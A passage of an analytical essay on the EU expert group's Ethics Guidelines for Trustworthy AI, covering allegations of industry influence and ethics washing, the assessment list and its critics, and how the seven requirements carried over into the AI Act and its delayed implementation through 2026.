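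Metzinger also described Ala-Pietilä's role. According to EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), Ala-Pietilä told Metzinger after several meetings to remove any reference to "non-negotiable" uses of AI. Metzinger's op-ed describes this more mildly, as a friendly request from the chair. Metzinger told EUobserver that industry representatives then issued an ultimatum: "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving".

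Another member, Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, supports part of this account. She told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, had made sure that the term "red lines" came out of the document. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment on this. The case against industry therefore rests on the accounts of two members, both of whom were on the losing side.

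Ala-Pietilä's motive is harder to judge. He had nine months to get 52 people to agree on a text, so he had an obvious reason to drop a word that might make some of them walk out, whatever he thought of it himself. His request shows that he put agreement ahead of a firm prohibition. Industry benefited in this case, but the request doesn't show that he was acting for industry.

Despite all this, Metzinger called the Guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud" but the best in the world on the subject, and added that the US and China had nothing comparable. In a passage that Häggström quotes, Metzinger praised their legal basis in European values as excellent and found the choice of abstract principles at least acceptable. He complained that the parts on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies had lost their substance.

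### What "ethics washing" means

Metzinger called what he had seen "ethics washing". Times Higher Education reported in April 2019 that he described it, at a conference of European university leaders in Paris, as an attempt to "organise and cultivate ethical debates" to delay or avoid regulation. His other example was a new institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich, to which Facebook had given $7.5 million. The institute's head, Christoph Lütge, replied that it had no obligation to Facebook, and that the outcome is what counts in ethics, even if a company's motives are questionable.

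Lütge's reply is useful because the charge combines a claim about motives with a claim about effects. Companies that want to delay a law may fail, and a sincere debate may delay one by accident. Evidence about motives is mostly second-hand. In *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), an interview in Forschung & Lehre, Metzinger said that large companies treated ethical standards as marketing and openly threatened to leave Europe if it regulated them. But he thought industry had one good argument, that high standards in Europe could drive innovative research to countries with low ones.

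*The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021), a critique of how the technology industry uses ethics, treats the episode Metzinger described as a particularly striking case of ethics washing. Schultz, Conti and Seele write in *Digital ethicswashing* (2024) that the practice has become an issue particularly since his criticism. They add that its growth has led critics to complain that ethics is being trivialised, which may even lead to "ethics bashing", the dismissal of ethics altogether. The Guidelines illustrate why that would be a mistake, since Metzinger needed ethical arguments to explain what was wrong with them.

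### Did industry dominate the group?

Counts of the group's industry representatives differ. Thierry Breton, then the EU's commissioner for the internal market, gave the official figures for the final membership of 50 in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (Breton, 2022). He listed 23 members from industry, 17 from academia and 10 from civil society and public bodies, of whom only six came from civil society. Klöver and Fanta also counted 23 company representatives but added three from lobby groups, bringing the total to 26, half of the original 52 members. They found only four experts in ethics.

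Pachl objected that the group was "too industry-dominated" and had no academic expert on data protection. Thibault Weber, who represented Europe's trade unions, told EUobserver that nobody knew what criteria the Commission had used to choose the members. His organisation got in only after one of its member unions gave up a place. EUobserver also reported that, according to internal documents, the Commission had originally planned for more civil-society experts and fewer companies. The Commission defended the group's range of expertise and said it had few ethicists because it did not work only on ethics. The group did also have to advise on investment, but the ethics guidelines were its first task.

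Ala-Pietilä's own position also drew criticism from Klöver and Fanta, who argued that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times: by its AI expert Markus Noga, by DIGITALEUROPE and by Ala-Pietilä as chair, since he sat on SAP's supervisory board. There is no sign that he steered the text for SAP's benefit. But his board seat gave him duties to the company, and a chair without such duties would have been easier to trust.

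EUobserver found that at least nine of the academics and civil-society members belonged to institutions with funding ties to large technology companies. Floridi's laboratory at Oxford received money from Google and Microsoft. Floridi saw no conflict of interest, and said that he did all his research and advisory work with full academic freedom. Mohamed Abdalla, a researcher at the University of Toronto, said that money need not change anyone's mind, but that academics who are critical of the companies are less likely to apply for posts that those companies fund.

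The distribution of seats explains only part of what happened. By the members' accounts, threats to leave shaped two of the most disputed passages, and a few determined people can make such a threat whatever their share of the seats. But the Commission wanted companies to adopt the Guidelines voluntarily, so losing a group of large firms would probably have been a bigger problem for it than losing a philosopher.

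Industry did not always get its way. Sabine Köszegi, who had called the group's discussions emotional, told EUobserver that a row broke out when Google's representative, Jakob Uszkoreit, proposed copying part of Google's own ethics guidelines into the text. She said nothing was wrong with the wording, but Google's conduct made people angry. The group rejected the proposal and also decided not to write its documents in Google Docs.

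### The case against voluntary ethics

Pachl objected to relying on voluntary guidelines, however well written, and called them "far too little". She wanted to know whether existing law protected consumers, who is liable when a product built by several companies causes harm, and how people can defend themselves against an automated decision. A company that ignores the Guidelines faces no penalty, so the firms most likely to follow them are those that would have behaved well anyway. Metzinger likewise wanted rules that were binding, enforceable and democratically legitimate. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation with a seat in the group, also pushed for regulation and red lines.

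In the one clear case of delay that Klöver and Fanta reported, the group suspended its discussion of new laws in November 2018 because it feared that the ethics guidelines would not be ready in time. Work on ethics therefore held up work on regulation, as the theory of ethics washing predicts, although the reason was a deadline and the pause lasted only months.

The group had an answer to the broader charge. It wrote in the draft that the Guidelines were neither a substitute for regulation nor meant to deter it. Smuha, the group's coordinator, presented them in a 2019 article as one step towards a wider system of AI governance. Floridi later described a similar progression to EUobserver, from principles to practices, requirements and standards. Smuha and Floridi both had a stake in the group's reputation, and the Guidelines could still deter regulation whatever the group said about them.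 The group's later policy recommendations are a better test.

### The recommendations of June 2019

AIhub's *EU artificial intelligence ethics checklist ready for testing* (2019) reports that Mariya Gabriel, the EU's commissioner for the digital economy, called the group's *Policy and Investment Recommendations* an "essential input" when the group released them. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl shared responsibility for drafting the proposals, an uneasy pairing because DIGITALEUROPE saw little need for stricter laws.

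Some of the 33 recommendations went further than the Guidelines. The group asked governments to ban large-scale scoring of individuals by AI, to commit not to carry out mass surveillance, and to set clear and strict rules for surveillance in the name of national security. It also urged them not to give AI systems legal personality. The group wanted the EU to check existing laws for gaps and to match any new duties to the level of risk, with a precautionary approach where the risk was unacceptable, but it warned against unnecessarily prescriptive rules.

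Many of the other recommendations dealt with money and skills. The group called for more public and private investment, better access to data, support for small companies, and places to test new systems. It wanted schools and universities to teach AI, and workers to be able to retrain. It also proposed 720 professorships in AI ethics, one for every major European university, according to *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, a 2020 article by Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group.

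The ban on mass scoring is the best evidence against the charge that the group existed only to postpone regulation. Within three months of publishing Guidelines without red lines, the group had in effect proposed one. Companies probably found the ban easy to accept, though, because its obvious target was the state. Pachl complained to EUobserver that the part on regulation had ended up "rather watered-down".

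By 2020, Metzinger was defending the group's proposals against the Commission. He and Coeckelbergh complained that the Commission had published its White Paper on AI, which outlined its plans for regulation, without waiting for the group's final results or even sending the members a copy. The White Paper left out the professorships and did not mention autonomous weapons. They concluded that the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

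## From voluntary checklist to binding law

The European Commission responded to the Guidelines on the day they came out with *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy paper without legal force. The Commission supported the seven requirements and encouraged companies and public bodies to apply them. It called ethical AI a "win-win proposition" because respect for people's rights would make the public more willing to accept AI and give European companies a brand known for safe products.

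The Commission also wrote that the requirements apply to all AI, but should apply more strictly to systems that could do people more harm. A program that recommends an unsuitable book does less damage than one that misdiagnoses cancer, so it needs less supervision. The AI Act later made this idea law, but in 2019 the Commission's next step was to test the assessment list at the end of the Guidelines.

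### The assessment list and its pilot

More than 350 stakeholders took part in a pilot of the list's first version, which ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019. The European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* lists three ways to give feedback: an online survey, examples of good practice shared through the European AI Alliance, and in-depth interviews. DataEthics' *New assessment list for trustworthy AI* reports fifty interviews, all with selected companies. Because participants were volunteers, the pilot could show whether willing organisations understood the questions, but not how reluctant ones would answer them.

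The Commission had announced that the group would update the Guidelines in early 2020, but the group revised only the assessment list, which became ALTAI. The Insight Centre hosts an online version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, which groups the questions under the seven requirements.

For applications that can harm individuals, the checklist includes the question "have redress by design mechanisms been put in place?", which the lawyer Sam Jungyun Choi highlighted on the Inside Privacy blog. Redress by design means planning the complaints process while building the system. Before using a loan program, for example, a bank would work out how applicants can challenge a refusal. But the bank could also answer yes if it only had a complaints address that nobody checks, and no outsider would find out. Another question is whether the organisation has a process for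 monitoring its adherence to the list, and the answer is only as informative as the answers to the other questions.

Roberto Zicari and colleagues published a fuller criticism in *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (2021). They described the list as static, although AI systems change over time. They also objected that the requirements are not tied to any field of use, so "fairness" is worded the same way for a hospital and an advertising firm, and that the expert group gave no worked examples of good practice. These criticisms are fair, but a self-assessment can still be useful to a small company that has never thought about redress. It becomes a problem when someone presents the result as proof that an AI system is trustworthy.

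The group's last document partly adapted its policy and investment recommendations to the public sector, healthcare and manufacturing, but contained no separate assessment lists for hospitals or factories.

### An outside assessment in Copenhagen

Zicari and colleagues proposed an alternative, Z-Inspection, in which a team of outside experts assesses a system using the Guidelines as its framework. The team first checks its members for conflicts of interest and agrees on what it will examine. It then works through realistic situations in which people use the system, and specialists from each field describe the problems they see in their own words. They match these problems to the four principles and seven requirements only afterwards, because experts who start from a list tend to find what is on it. Finally, the team discusses the conflicts it has found and makes recommendations.

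Their 2021 paper applies the method to software that monitors emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. The patient's chances fall with every minute without resuscitation, so a faster or more certain diagnosis over the phone could save lives. Philosophers, lawyers, doctors, social scientists and computer scientists discussed the system with the people responsible for it at the city's emergency services.

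They could draw on a randomised trial by Stig Nikolaj Blomberg and colleagues, published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2021. The software processed about 169,000 calls. On its own it detected 85.0% of confirmed cardiac arrests, against 77.5% for dispatchers without its alerts, but it also raised many more false alarms. Among the calls it flagged, dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 93.1% of cardiac arrests, compared with 90.5% for those who did not see it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

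So the software beat the dispatchers but did not clearly help them. The assessors pointed to several possible problems. The software could not explain its alerts, and it was unclear how much weight dispatchers should give them. The assessors also worried that the training recordings covered too few accents and languages, so the software might work less well for some callers, and that false alarms could cause harm.

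A self-assessment could easily have missed the main difficulty. Copenhagen had a human in the loop for every call, which looks like good human oversight, but the benefit disappeared in the handover from software to human. The method also has limits. Blomberg, who led the trial, co-wrote the assessment paper, so the "independent" team was not made up entirely of outsiders. The paper has some forty authors, and few companies could assemble a group like that for each product.

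### The seven requirements in the AI Act

The AI Act cites the Guidelines in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law without creating duties. According to the European Commission's *Recital 7*, common rules for high-risk AI should take the Guidelines into account. *Recital 27*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists all seven requirements but renames them "non-binding ethical principles". It omits the four principles from which the expert group had derived the requirements.

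The binding rules are in the Act's articles, and most of those that resemble the Guidelines apply only to high-risk AI. This category covers sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Providers, who develop these systems or sell them under their own name, have most of the duties. Deployers, who use the systems, have some.

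| Requirement in the Guidelines | Closest binding rules in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use (Article 14), and deployers must give that job to competent staff (Article 26). |
| Technical robustness and safety | Providers must manage risks throughout the life cycle (Article 9) and ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). |
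| Privacy and data governance | Training and test data must meet quality criteria (Article 10). Privacy remains mainly a matter for data protection law. |
| Transparency | Systems must keep logs (Article 12) and come with usable instructions (Article 13). People must learn when they are dealing with AI or looking at a deepfake (Article 50). |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Providers must look for harmful bias in their data (Article 10), and some deployers must assess the effects on fundamental rights (Article 27). |
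| Societal and environmental well-being | Very little. Article 95 encourages voluntary codes. |
| Accountability | Providers need technical documentation (Article 11), a quality management system (Article 17) and a conformity assessment (Article 43). Breaches can lead to fines (Article 99). |

The match is loosest for transparency. The Guidelines called for explanations suited to the person affected, while Article 13 covers what a provider tells the organisation that uses its system. Article 86 is more useful to a rejected job applicant because it gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI.

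Well-being stayed largely voluntary. Article 95, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the authorities to help organisations draw up codes of conduct, which may cover elements of the Guidelines and ways to reduce a system's environmental impact. The SDI Alliance, which campaigns for sustainable digital infrastructure, lists a few firmer provisions, such as the Commission's duty to request technical standards on the energy and resources that high-risk systems consume. But the Alliance calls companies' obligations "meager". Providers of general-purpose models must document energy use, though no article requires them to reduce it.

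One reason may be that well-being is hard to turn into a product rule. An inspector can more easily check whether a recruitment program keeps logs than whether it is good for society. This explanation is weaker for the environment, since electricity use is easy to measure.

### From critical concerns to bans

Article 5 of the Act contains the red lines that the Guidelines lack. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices. The clearest change from the Guidelines is that the Act bans social scoring by companies and public authorities where it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to harmful treatment in an unrelated context. A city that moved low scorers down the list for public housing would probably break the law, rather than just have to justify its scheme.

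The Act restricts identification without consent but does not ban it entirely. Police may not use real-time facial recognition or similar techniques in public places, except for purposes such as searching for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Nobody may build face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras. The Act also prohibits predicting, solely from profiling, that a particular person will commit a crime. This settles part of the Guidelines' hard case of predictive policing, but the ban does not cover software that predicts where crimes will happen.

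The AI Act addresses covert AI mostly by requiring disclosure under Article 50, and it also bans harmful manipulation. It does not cover autonomous weapons, because it exempts military uses.

The longer-term concerns returned in the Act, which has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, with extra duties for the most capable. Recital 110 mentions models that escape human control, copy themselves or train other models. This is close to the draft's deleted footnote on self-improving AI. There is no sign that lawmakers took the idea from the footnote, and the debate that followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 is a likelier source.

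### How much the Act owes to the Guidelines

The recitals show that lawmakers wanted to connect the Act with the Guidelines, but not that any particular rule would be missing without the expert group. The drafting history is better evidence of the group's influence on specific rules.

In its 2020 White Paper, the Commission reported that the pilot had shown existing laws already reflected several requirements, but in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. Its 2021 proposal for the Act made all three mandatory for high-risk AI and stated that the minimum requirements for such systems were derived from the Guidelines. The Commission has also called the expert group's work "central" to its approach. It had a reason to say so, since a law looks more legitimate if it grew out of a long consultation. Still, the proposal filled specific gaps that the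 White Paper had identified, which is strong evidence that the group's work influenced the law.

Without that history, the similarities would be weak evidence of influence, because many other documents had similar content. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 sets of AI principles in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019). Transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy each appeared in more than half of them, but none appeared in all 84, and the documents differed on what the words meant and how to put them into practice. Only 14 mentioned sustainability. A legislator who had never seen the Guidelines could have found most of the seven requirements elsewhere. The requirement covering sustainability would have been the least likely to turn up, and the Act left it mainly voluntary.

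The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, produced the most important alternative. Its AI Principles, which 42 countries adopted in May 2019, also use the term "trustworthy AI". They cover inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. Nozha Boujemaa, a vice-chair of the EU's expert group, also belonged to the OECD's.

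The OECD's text is shorter and has no assessment list, but governments adopted it themselves, and half of it is recommendations to them on research, skills and cooperation. It also puts benefits to people and the planet first, whereas the expert group had dropped beneficence as a principle. It treats privacy as one value among several instead of giving it a separate heading. The Act's legal definition of an AI system is largely the OECD's, not the expert group's.

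The Act takes its legal machinery from EU product-safety law, which has long governed goods such as toys and lifts. A manufacturer assesses a product against essential requirements, sometimes with an outside body, then puts a CE mark on it. If the manufacturer follows official technical standards, the authorities presume that the product complies. None of this machinery comes from the Guidelines. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added the chapter on general-purpose models to the Commission's proposal, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Guidelines probably had the most influence on which topics the high-risk rules would cover, and much less on whom the rules would bind or how they would be enforced.

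### Trustworthiness and acceptable risk

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute see a problem with mixing ethics and product safety. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (2024), they argue that the Act conflates trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk, because it treats a system as trustworthy if experts judge its risks acceptable. Their review of research on AI in the public sector found that trust also depends on many other factors, including what people think of the institution that uses the system. They conclude that the EU is overselling what the Act can do, and that people may trust systems more or less than is warranted.

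Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to reduce the risks of a high-risk system until the remaining risk is "acceptable", and the provider is the first to decide whether it is. A benefits office might buy fraud-detection software that passes every test, and claimants who have had bad experiences with that office could still reasonably distrust it. This is mainly an objection to the promise of trust. The safety rules can make software less dangerous even if nobody trusts it, and they would be worth having even if they weren't presented as a way to build trust. The objection also applies less to the Guidelines, which recommended that developers involve the people a system affects.

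### What applied in December 2026

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with duties starting in stages. The first eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and duties for providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The Commission could enforce those providers' duties from 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Most of Article 50 has also applied since August 2026, though providers of generative systems already on sale had until 2 December to start marking their output as artificial.

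The high-risk rules were also due to start in August 2026. But on 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted them the following July. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These rules, including those on oversight, data quality and robustness, are the ones that correspond most closely to the Guidelines.

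The official reason for the delay was that companies could not prepare properly without technical standards and national authorities in place. The standards were indeed late. The European Parliament notes that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, only in October 2026. Such standards turn phrases such as "effectively overseen" into something an engineer can test, a step the Guidelines had left to each organisation's judgement.

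The amendments also weakened a duty on staff training. Organisations previously had to ensure that employees who work with AI knew enough about it. They now have to take measures to support those employees' learning, but don't have to guarantee any level of knowledge. Article 95 stayed voluntary. But lawmakers added a ninth ban, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. It took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced. The expert group's draft did not include such systems among its concerns, and lawmakers were responding to apps that had come into widespread use since then.

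Data protection and equality law already bind companies that sell recruitment software, but the Act's rules on human oversight will not apply for another year. A product on the EU market by then will be exempt from most of the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly. If the product is intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030.
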